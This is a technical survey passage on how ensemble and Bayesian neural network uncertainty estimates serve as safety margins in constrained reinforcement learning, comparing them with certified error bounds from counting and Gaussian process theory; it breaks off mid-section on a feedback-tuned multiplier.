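# Ensemble and Bayesian neural network uncertainty as safety margins in reinforcement learning

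## What a certified error bound guarantees and why deep methods do without one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep something undesirable, such as collisions, below a set level. Many methods fit a model to past experience, use it to predict how much harm a plan would do, and discard plans whose predicted harm is too high. Because these predictions can be wrong, designers add a safety margin, which is an extra amount of predicted harm.

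Control theorists set the safety margin from a proven bound on the model's error. Deep reinforcement learning, where the model is a neural network, rarely has such a bound, so designers usually base the margin on a measurement instead. They either train several networks on the same or resampled data and measure how much the predictions disagree (an ensemble), or treat the network's weights as uncertain and measure how much the prediction varies over plausible weights (a Bayesian neural network). Whether such a measurement can replace a proven bound depends on what the bound guarantees.

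### Cost budgets and safety margins

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, pays a cost $c(s,a)$, and moves to a new state with probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that it does not know. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The task is to find the policy that solves

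$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The cost budget $d$ is the largest expected total cost the policy may incur.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the setting with robot navigation, where the reward is the negative distance to a destination and each collision has a cost of 1. Suppose such a robot works in a warehouse with a cost budget of 0.1 per trip, which (ignoring discounting) allows an average of one collision in ten trips. Its learned model forecasts an expected cost of 0.06 for a shortcut between two shelves. With no margin, the robot takes the shortcut. Adding a margin of 0.05 raises the forecast to 0.11, which is over budget, so the robot takes a longer route.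 If the shortcut's true expected cost is 0.12, a margin of 0.04 or less would let the robot take it and exceed the budget. Because the budget limits an average over trips, a policy that stays within it can still cause a collision on a particular trip.

Engineers who work on robust predictive control have long set such a margin by constraint tightening. Their controller plans a short sequence of moves on a model, executes the first move, and plans again. Suppose the model's prediction of the robot's position is off by at most 0.1 m per step, and a feedback rule halves any existing deviation at each step. The robot then strays from its plan by at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which stays below 0.2 m. The designer therefore moves the wall 0.2 m inward in the planner's map. Any plan that respects the shifted wall keeps the robot clear of the real one, for every sequence of errors within the limit.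 The guarantee fails if the error can exceed 0.1 m. On a wet floor where it can reach 0.15 m, for example, the deviation can approach 0.3 m, which is more than the margin allows.

### What "certified" adds

For a learned model, the counterpart of the 0.1 m figure is a certified error bound. Let $f(x)$ be the true quantity at input $x$ (for a robot, typically a pair of state and action), let $\mu(x)$ be the model's prediction, and let $b(x)$ be the claimed limit on the error. The bound is certified at confidence $1-\delta$ if, under stated assumptions, one can prove that

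$$\Pr\big(\,|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le b(x) \ \text{ for all } x\,\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A certified bound puts "for all $x$" inside the probability, so with probability $1-\delta$ the intervals contain the truth at every input. A weaker statement puts it outside, so the interval at each input taken alone contains the truth with probability 95%. With 256 possible inputs, such intervals miss the truth at about 13 of them on average, and a search for routes that look good tends to find those inputs. This problem grows with the number of policies the search compares.

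The certified bound limits the error between the model and the world and does not depend on the policy, so if it holds, it holds wherever a policy may lead. The designer can therefore search over a million policies, using the same data that trained the model, and the bound applies to whichever one the search returns.

### Counting visits in a small world

The simplest certified bound applies when states and actions are few enough to list. The agent counts how often it has tried each state-action pair, $n(s,a)$, and estimates the transition probabilities $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ by the observed frequencies. The error at each pair can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap.

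Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a method they call CAP, use the limit

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln \frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}\,,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The factor $|\mathcal S|$ is there because each pair has that many probabilities to estimate. The logarithm is the price of covering all pairs at once: the proof divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them, so each single estimate must meet a stricter standard. That price is low, since a thousandfold increase in the number of pairs adds only about 7 to the logarithm.

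### Gaussian processes and the limit on complexity

Counting fails when inputs are continuous, because the robot never visits exactly the same position twice. It has to generalize from each position to nearby ones, and the classic tool for this is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. Noisy observations at some inputs then give a posterior mean $\mu_T(x)$, used as the prediction, and a posterior standard deviation $\sigma_T(x)$, which is small near the data and returns to its prior value far from it.

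The standard deviation alone certifies nothing. Its formula contains the locations of the observations but not the observed values, so a function much rougher than the kernel suggests leaves $\sigma_T$ exactly as it was. The proof needs a limit on roughness from elsewhere. Every kernel comes with a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and with a norm $\|f\|_k$ that is large for functions that are rough by that kernel's standard. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that if $f$ belongs to this family and the noise never exceeds a known size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all inputs and all times simultaneously,

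$$|\mu_T(x) - f(x)| \le \beta_{T+1}^{1/2}\,\sigma_T(x), \qquad \beta_t = 2\|f\|_k^2 + 300\,\Gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $\Gamma_t$, the maximum information gain, is the most that $t$ observations at well-chosen inputs could reveal about $f$.

One step of the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the error at $x$ is at most $\sigma_T(x)$ times the distance between $\mu_T$ and $f$, measured in a norm that depends on the data. This distance does not depend on $x$, so bounding it once bounds the error at every input.

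The multiplier can be very large. Take a norm of 1, noise of size 1, an information gain of 10, $\delta = 0.05$ and $t$ = 1,000. The formula above then multiplies the standard deviation by about 1,700. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced it with

$$B + R\sqrt{2\,(\Gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}\,,$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the norm and $R$ describes the scale of the noise. For the same numbers this comes to about 6.3. The improvement made the bound usable in practice on problems of modest size.

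Chowdhury and Gopalan assume a known bound $B$ on the norm, and their algorithm takes it as an input alongside the kernel and the noise scale. Srinivas and colleagues remark that a user without such a bound can start from a small guess and double it whenever it proves too low. Their remark concerns regret, the reward lost by not knowing the best action from the start, so a low guess loses some reward for a while. In a safety problem, a low guess makes the margin too thin, and the robot may hit the shelf before the error shows up in the data.

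Data can put a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound. Any function that fits every observation will still fit after one adds a second function that is zero at each observed input, and scaling up the added function makes the norm as large as one likes. The family assumption is also somewhat less mild than it looks. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for most common kernels, functions in the family can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the approximating function may have a very large norm. They also point out that a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process itself has an infinite norm almost surely. Someone who takes the process literally as a description of their beliefs has therefore not assumed a finite $B$, and needs a different theorem.

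A wrong kernel is an easier problem. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives conditions under which the bound still holds. The bound needs no change if the function family of the kernel in use contains that of the true kernel and no function's norm is larger under the kernel in use. For the squared exponential kernel, this means that a length-scale (the distance over which values stay similar) no longer than the true one is harmless. In other cases the user must enlarge the noise variance and the standard deviation and add a term that depends on the measured values, all in proportion to a known limit on how wrong the kernel is. The user then needs that limit instead of the true kernel, and the limit is perhaps easier to guess.

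### From an error bound to a safe policy

An error bound limits the model's mistakes one step at a time, while the budget concerns the total cost of a whole trip. Ma and colleagues connect the two with a result they call the cost simulation lemma. Let $\rho_T^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends at each pair in the real world, and $\rho_{\hat T}^\pi(s,a)$ the same share inside the learned model. Let $V(s)$ be the true future cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$. Fix a class $\mathcal F$ of functions and a scale $M$ (the published lemma writes it $\beta$) such that $V$ is $M$ times a member of $\mathcal F$ for every policy. Then

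$$\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_T^\pi - \rho_{\hat T}^\pi\big)\,c \;\le\; \gamma M \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\hat T}^\pi(s,a)\; d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big).$$

The distance $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the largest gap, over functions in $\mathcal F$, between a function's average under the model's next-state distribution and its average under the true one.

The proof replaces the real world with the model one step at a time. It compares a trajectory that follows the model for the first $k$ steps and reality from then on with one that follows the model for $k+1$ steps. The two differ in a single transition, after which both continue in reality with expected cost $V$. The difference in expected total cost is therefore $\gamma^{k+1}$ times the gap between the average of $V$ over next states under $T$ and under $\hat T$, and that gap is at most $M d_{\mathcal F}$. Summing these differences over all $k$ gives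 the difference between a trajectory entirely in reality and one entirely in the model, which proves the lemma. The gaps occur at the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model, which the agent can compute without running the real robot.

Now suppose that the agent has a function $u$ that is at least $d_{\mathcal F}$ at every pair. Dividing the lemma by $1-\gamma$ and putting $u$ in place of the unknown distance gives

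$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho_{\hat T}^\pi(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a) + \gamma M u(s,a)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the policy's predicted cost in the model when $\gamma M u(s,a)$ is added to the cost of each step. If the planner accepts only policies whose inflated cost is at most $d$, their true cost is also at most $d$. The bound $u$ must be valid at every state-action pair because nobody knows which pairs the chosen policy will visit until the planner has finished.

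In their tabular theorem, Ma and colleagues take $\mathcal F$ to be the functions with values between −1 and 1, and $u$ to be the count-based limit above. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the inflated constraint also satisfies the true one. A corollary extends this guarantee to all $K$ policies that the agent deploys during $K$ episodes of training, with an extra factor of $K$ inside the logarithm.

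The constant deserves a check, because the published proof contains a slip. Ma and colleagues equate $d_{\mathcal F}$ with the total variation distance, whereas for this class of functions it is twice as large. When costs lie between 0 and 1, the error cancels. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the future cost $V$ then lies between 0 and 100, and subtracting 50 from it everywhere leaves the gap between two averages unchanged. A scale of 50 is therefore enough, and half the scale times twice the distance gives the same product. (The proof's first line also carries a stray factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and uses the model's $V$ where the true one belongs. The lemma itself is correct.)

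### What the certificate costs

Take a grid of 64 cells, 4 actions, 1,000 samples of every pair, $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1. The count-based limit is

$$u = \sqrt{\tfrac{64}{8 \times 1000}\,\ln\tfrac{4 \times 64 \times 4}{0.05}} = \sqrt{0.008 \times 9.93} \approx 0.28.$$

The scale $M$ is 100, so the inflation is 0.99 × 100 × 0.28, or about 28 per step, although no step can cost more than 1. Over a discounted trip the margin adds up to roughly 2,800, while the worst possible policy has a true cost of 100. Every policy, including one that keeps the robot parked, therefore fails every meaningful budget.

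Slack in the formula explains only part of this inflation. A sharper standard inequality for observed frequencies lowers 0.28 to about 0.16 and the inflation to about 16. Most of the inflation comes from $M$, which allows for a misjudged transition moving the robot from a place where it never collides to one where it collides at every later step. Reducing the inflation to 0.1 per step with the published formula requires about 78 million samples of each pair, or 20 billion in all.

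Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a grid with these dimensions and this discount factor, collecting 500 samples in each of 30 rounds, or about 59 per pair if spread evenly. At that count the formula gives 1.16, which exceeds the largest possible total variation distance. They acknowledge that the proven penalty may leave the planner with no solution, and in practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ with an adjustable multiplier $\kappa$. The theorem corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 8.9 at $\delta = 0.05$, while the fixed values they tried on the grid were at most 0.1.

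Deep methods do without certificates partly because the certificates are this loose and partly because the methods often cannot compute them. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels practically never recurs, so visit counts stay at 0 or 1. Exact Gaussian process regression uses a matrix with one row per observation, which becomes unwieldy at the hundreds of thousands of steps that image-based tasks take. Neural networks after ordinary training have no accepted counterpart of the norm limit from which to derive a multiplier.

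### The assumption of a well-calibrated model

What the deep literature does instead is to write the conclusion of the missing theorem down as an assumption. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, give the version that later work has adopted. They call a model calibrated if there are multipliers $\beta_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, jointly for all times, states and actions,

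$$|f(s,a) - \mu_t(s,a)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(s,a).$$

This assumption has the same form as the Gaussian process theorem. Curi and colleagues, who study exploration rather than safety, observe that Gaussian processes provably satisfy it when the true function has a finite norm. They write that neural networks "are not calibrated in general" and refer to a recalibration method by Kuleshov and colleagues as a way to meet the condition. This method adjusts a model's stated confidence until it matches how often its predictions are correct on held-out data. It controls only an average over data like the held-out sample, so an interval that is right 95% of the time on average may still be wrong throughout one corner of the warehouse, which the assumption does not allow.

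The step from theorem to assumption is easiest to see in papers that contain both. As and colleagues define a well-calibrated model in the same way, cite a lemma that a Gaussian process is one if the norm of the dynamics is bounded, and prove that their algorithm stays within budget in every episode with probability $1-\delta$. The proof also needs smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a set of policies known to be safe at the start. In the theory, the plausible models are those within a tube of width $\beta\sigma$ around the prediction, and the proof depends on the true dynamics lying inside that tube. For tasks with camera input, they train an ensemble and use its members as the set of plausible models. That set contains the true dynamics only if one network is exactly right, so the theorem no longer applies. Planning for the worst network may still be sensible, and their experiments suggest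 that it helps. They also give the agent 200,000 steps of data collection before safety counts, arguing that a network with random initial weights offers no basis for safe behaviour.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern. A robot car must reach a goal behind three tyres, and it hands control to a cautious backup policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of further cost reaches the budget. At each step, the forecast adds the model's uncertainty, multiplied by a factor that the safety theorem specifies, to the cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a four-dimensional state, and costs and kernel values no greater than 1, that factor is $297\beta$ divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem assumes a known norm limit $B$, a safe backup policy and a well-calibrated model. The implementation uses the standard deviation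 across an ensemble of networks as the uncertainty, which Wendl and colleagues report to be reliable in practice. In five training runs on the real car, the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that the margin was wide enough for that car on that course, but not for states the car never reached, which the calibration assumption also covers.

The Gaussian process bound also depends on a number that no data set can confirm, the norm limit. This limits how sharply a robot's motion can change with its position and speed, so an engineer who knows the machine can at least argue over it. Given this limit, the theorem gives both the shape of the margin and a sufficient multiplier. For an ensemble, the calibration assumption concerns the outcome of a training run instead. It requires that wherever the networks are wrong, they also disagree by at least a fixed fraction of the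 error. Knowing the robot does not help to judge that, and no theorem supplies the multiplier, so the designer has to choose or tune it.

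## How ensembles and Bayesian networks produce an uncertainty estimate

A margin of the form $\beta\sigma$ requires a value of $\sigma$ at every input. Deep methods estimate $\sigma$ from how much predictions vary across several networks, or across several draws of one network's weights. The meaning of this variation depends on what makes the networks differ.

### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work adapts. Each network has two outputs for an input $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and treats the observed value $y$ as a draw from the Gaussian distribution that they define. Training minimises, summed over the data,

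$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The first term penalises a large predicted variance. The second penalises prediction error, but less when the predicted variance is large. If the squared error near some input averages $E$, the sum is smallest when the predicted variance there is $E$. The network therefore learns how widely outcomes scatter around its prediction without needing noise labels.

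The designer trains $M$ such networks, often five, each with different random initial weights and a different random ordering of the data. The loss has many local minima, so the networks learn different functions. Training pushes their predictions closer together where there is plenty of data, but they can differ elsewhere, so designers treat disagreement as a sign of missing data.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of ensemble to dynamics models, which predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. They trained each of their five networks on its own set of $N$ transitions, drawn with replacement from the $N$ on record, so each set contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made their results worse,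 and they gave every network all the data. Practice on resampling still varies. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) describe a widely copied habit of training seven networks and keeping the five most accurate on validation data. They found no published reason for this habit.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose one picks a member of the ensemble at random and then draws an outcome from its Gaussian. The variance of that outcome has two parts:

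$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}, \qquad \bar\mu(x)=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m(x).$$

The average predicted noise estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment. The variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.

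Suppose a robot is about to turn beside a shelf, and three networks predict its clearance afterwards. Their means are 20, 23 and 26 cm, and their predicted standard deviations are 2, 3 and 4 cm. The average predicted noise variance is (4 + 9 + 16)/3 ≈ 9.7 cm². The means average 23 cm, with a variance of (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 cm². The total variance is about 15.7 cm², which gives a standard deviation of about 4 cm. More practice at this turn should reduce the variance between the means but leave the noise variance roughly unchanged.

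The 6 is a rough figure because the ensemble has so few members. Dividing by $M$ makes the variance of the means smaller, on average, than a very large ensemble would give, by a third for three members and by a fifth for five.

How the uncertainty divides into the two parts also depends on what the model can observe. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. If a warehouse floor is sometimes wet, the extra skidding is noise when the robot has no moisture sensor, but the networks can learn to predict it when the robot has one.

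### The scores in common use

Several scores reduce these outputs to a single number per input. The common ones have the following values for the turn beside the shelf.

| Score | Formula | Value at the turn | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | $\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}$ | 2.4 cm | disagreement only |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the total variance | 4.0 cm | disagreement and predicted noise |
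| Largest pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2$ | 6 cm | disagreement only |
| Largest predicted noise | $\max_m\lVert\Sigma_m\rVert_F$ | 4 cm | predicted noise only |

The norm in the last row is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\Sigma_m$ collects the noise that member $m$ predicts for each component of the next state. The names vary between papers. Lu and colleagues use "ensemble standard deviation" for the square root of the total, as in the table, while other papers use it for the standard deviation of the means alone. A multiplier tuned for one of these scores does not carry over to another.

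The largest predicted noise comes from *MOPO* (2020), a method that learns a policy from a fixed data set and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its model is uncertain. The paper argues that an ensemble helps with epistemic uncertainty and that a learned variance can recover aleatoric uncertainty, so it takes the maximum of the learned variances over the ensemble to capture both. However, the formula does not contain $\mu_m$, so the score is the same whether the members predict identical or very different next states. Later work still treats the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *VIPO* (2025) repeats that it covers both kinds, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in *MOPO*-style methods as ensemble disagreement, which the formula does not compute.

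The difference between ensemble disagreement and predicted noise matters most where data are missing. Suppose that in an aisle the robot has never entered, the three networks predict clearances of 5, 23 and 41 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Compared with the familiar turn, the largest pairwise difference rises from 6 to 36 cm, while the largest predicted noise falls from 4 to 1 cm. A planner penalised for predicted noise would therefore prefer the unknown aisle. Training does not prevent this, because a network's predicted variance is arbitrary on inputs unlike its training data, as Chua and colleagues point out.

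The score still works better than this example suggests. One reason is that the training loss makes the learned variance settle at the average squared error, which includes any systematic error in the mean. A deterministic simulator has no noise, so the learned variance reflects the network's own misfit, and inputs that resemble hard training cases get a high score. Lu and colleagues tested the score in such simulators and found that it followed the true error only somewhat less closely than the ensemble standard deviation did. On a real robot with noise, the same penalty would fall on well-explored but noisy places, and more data would not remove it. A planner that samples outcomes from the model already includes that noise in its expected cost, so adding a margin for it counts it twice.

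### Approximate Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights $\theta$ and updates it on the data $\mathcal D$ to a posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$. To predict, one draws several sets of weights from the posterior and runs the network with each. These networks are treated as ensemble members, so the same variance formula applies. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is infeasible, so methods approximate it in different ways.

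Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. Using independent Gaussians doubles the number of parameters to train. It also means the method cannot represent correlations between weights, such as when a change in one weight compensates for a change in another.

The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the trained weights $\hat\theta$, with covariance $\mathcal H^{-1}$, where $\mathcal H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\hat\theta$. The more sharply the loss rises in a direction, the smaller the Gaussian's variance in that direction. For a network with a million weights, $\mathcal H$ has a trillion entries, so designers often apply the method only to the last layer. The resulting estimate omits uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers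 compute.

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging Gaussian, reads the posterior off the training run. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, let gradient descent continue with a modified learning-rate schedule, so that the weights keep wandering around a good solution, and they fit a Gaussian to the weights visited along the way:

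$$q(\theta)=\mathcal N\Big(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$ is the average of the visited weights, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ estimates the covariance between weights from the last part of training. The width of this distribution depends on the learning rate used while collecting these weights, which the user has to tune.

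Monte Carlo dropout requires the least computation of the four methods. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, so each run gives a slightly different answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that a posterior has to depend on the data, while the dropout rate is often fixed regardless of the data. With a fixed rate, the variation between runs need not shrink as data accumulate.

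A network's posterior has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. Bayesian approximations such as SWAG and last-layer Laplace usually describe the area around one peak, while an ensemble reaches several peaks but keeps only one point at each. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether combining the two would help. They trained each of their image, text and molecule models 30 times, added a SWAG or last-layer Laplace distribution around each solution, and built ensembles of up to 20. On data like the training data, large ensembles of plain networks predicted better than large ensembles of the Bayesian versions. The Bayesian versions did slightly better on unfamiliar data but were often less accurate on familiar data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that Jordahn and colleagues call the gold standard,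 can approximate the posterior more closely, but the largest trial of it needed tens of millions of passes through a small image data set. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results often differ substantially from those of approximations that need less computation.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have mostly chosen among these methods by how much memory and computation they need. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, which learns to steer robots from camera images under a limit on safety violations. LAMBDA uses SWAG because SWAG needs less memory and computation than an ensemble of its large model.

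### What the spread leaves out

An ensemble's prediction depends on two accidents: the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and the particular data that the robot happened to collect. If $\hat f$ is a trained network's prediction, its variance over both splits as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat f) = \mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{seed}}(\hat f)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{data}}\big(\mathbb E_{\text{seed}}[\hat f]\big).$$

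An ensemble whose members all train on the same data can estimate only the variance that comes from the random seed. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) measured how much variance this misses on a one-dimensional toy problem by training networks on 20 fresh data sets with 10 seeds each. The spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was smaller than the variance across all these networks. Ensembles trained on resampled data also underestimated it, since resampling can only reuse points from the original data.

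The size of an ordinary ensemble's shortfall depends on the problem, and Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found it moderate. Their target is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, which is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. They prove that an estimate from networks trained on randomly reweighted data converges to this target as the amount of data grows, and they split the estimate into a seed part and a resampling part. On four classification tasks, ranging from 900 images of skin lesions to the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. An ordinary ensemble recovered 0.83 to 0.94 of the seed part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order.

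Together these ratios put the ordinary ensemble at roughly 54% to 78% of the full estimate. When mutual information is small, it grows in proportion to variance, so the corresponding standard deviation would be about 12% to 27% too low, and a multiplier of 1.4 would make up the difference. This is encouraging for ensembles, but the proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which Jain and Bates call tenuous for deep networks. The proof also holds only in the limit of ever more data, so it is a weaker guide where data are scarce.

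Without it, part of the error appears in neither term. If every member is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the members agree and the spread is small. In the example of the shortcut between two shelves, the forecast cost is 0.06 and the budget is 0.1. Suppose this forecast is the average of five networks' predictions, which have a standard deviation of 0.01. The same five predictions could come from networks with or without a shared error. If the networks' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average is typically off by $0.01/\sqrt5$, about 0.0045, and a margin equal to the spread is more than enough. If they also share an error of 0.06, the true cost is 0.12 and the margin would have to be six times the spread.

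*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) identifies two sources of epistemic uncertainty besides limited data, and either can produce such a shared error. One is a model family that does not contain the truth, which leaves an error even with unlimited data. Because the robot has no moisture sensor, all five networks learn the same average braking distance, which is too short on a wet day. The other is a shift between the training data and the place of use. In an aisle with no data, networks of the same architecture may extend the trend from the neighbouring aisles in the same way.

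Jiménez and colleagues show that an error shared by all the networks in an ensemble can appear as predicted noise instead of disagreement. On the left of their toy problem, the true function oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise. Regularization, which favours simple functions, kept the networks from following the oscillation, so they all fit similar smooth curves through it. Their spread there was low, but their predicted noise was high because the learned variance included the errors of the fit. A safety margin based only on the epistemic part, measured by the spread, would ignore this predicted noise, the only sign of trouble. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error on held-out data.

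A network's architecture can make ensemble members so similar that they agree even when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that repeatedly average information between neighbouring points of a graph. This smoothing drives separately trained members to nearly the same function. The members still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew, and using an ensemble improved the likelihood of the data by less than 3%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also warns that members can converge to highly correlated solutions.

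The spread also depends on training settings that have nothing to do with the robot. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows how in a linear model with more weights than data points. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover and leaves the rest at their random starting values, so two members' predictions at a new input differ only because of those leftover values. If the starting weights have variance $\alpha^2$ and the Bayesian prior variance is $\tau^2$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the exact posterior variance. With the same data, doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance and doubles the margin. A tuned multiplier could correct this, because the spread differs from the exact posterior's only by a constant factor. But if the training loss has a single best solution, as it does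 once one adds a penalty on large weights, all members converge to it and the spread vanishes whether or not the solution is right, and no multiplier can restore it.

### Taking the worst of M models

Some methods set the safety margin implicitly through the number of models they use, rather than through a chosen multiplier. LAMBDA draws several models from its SWAG posterior (five in the published illustration), simulates the policy in each, and requires the largest predicted cost to stay within the budget. ACTSAFE does much the same with the members of an ensemble.

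If the predicted costs are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of five is on average 1.16$\sigma$ above the mean, and the largest of four is 1.03$\sigma$ above. Using the largest prediction is therefore like using a multiplier of about 1 on the standard deviation, whereas the improved Gaussian process bound in the earlier example had a multiplier of 6.3. The margin is also random, and in one case in 32 all five predictions fall below the mean, so the "worst" forecast is lower than the best single guess.

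How often such a margin fails has a simple answer in the most favourable case. Suppose the posterior is exact, so that, given the data, the true model is distributed just like the sampled ones. For a policy fixed before the sampling, the true cost and the $M$ predicted costs are then $M+1$ draws from a single distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The truth exceeds the worst of the samples with probability

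$$\frac{1}{M+1},$$

which is 17% for five models and 20% for four. The argument does not need Gaussian costs. To bring the figure down to 5% takes 19 models, and to 1% takes 99. When reward pushes the robot to spend its whole budget, each of these failures is a broken budget. A planner that optimises the policy against the sampled models breaks the condition that the policy was fixed first.

As and colleagues assume that their posterior gives the true model some probability. That would justify taking the maximum over all plausible models, as their mathematical formulation does, but five models drawn from the posterior can easily miss the region that contains the true one.

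The uncertainty estimate also depends on how long each simulated trip keeps the same sampled model. Chua and colleagues describe simulating a plan either with one network for the whole trip or with a network picked afresh at every step. Suppose the networks' predictions of the cost per step differ with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a network that predicts high at one step predicts high at all of them. Over 100 steps, the predicted trip costs then have a standard deviation of 0.1 if each trip keeps its network. If the network changes at every step, the differences partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 0.01. LAMBDA keeps one sampled model for the whole simulated trip, which preserves the larger spread.

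None of this helps when the networks share an error. For the shortcut with a forecast cost of 0.06 and a spread of 0.01, the highest forecast among five networks averages about 0.072. That is within the budget of 0.1, but the true cost is 0.12. The ensemble would need more than 500 million networks for its highest forecast to average 0.12.

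## Margins added to learned dynamics models

A planner can add the spread of the sampled models' predictions to the cost of every step, require a plan to stay within budget in every sampled model, or hand control to a cautious policy when the forecast cost gets too high. The designer must also choose how wide to make the margin and what the robot does when no plan qualifies. In most of the methods below, the software computes a different quantity from the one in the safety argument, so the evidence for the software's safety comes from its experiments.

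### A multiplier set by feedback

The proof behind CAP needs a penalty at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. In the deep version, Ma and colleagues use $\kappa\,u(s,a)$ instead, where $u$ is a score computed from an ensemble. They change the multiplier $\kappa$ after every episode:

$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \kappa_t + \alpha\,(\hat J_c(\pi_t) - d)\big).$$

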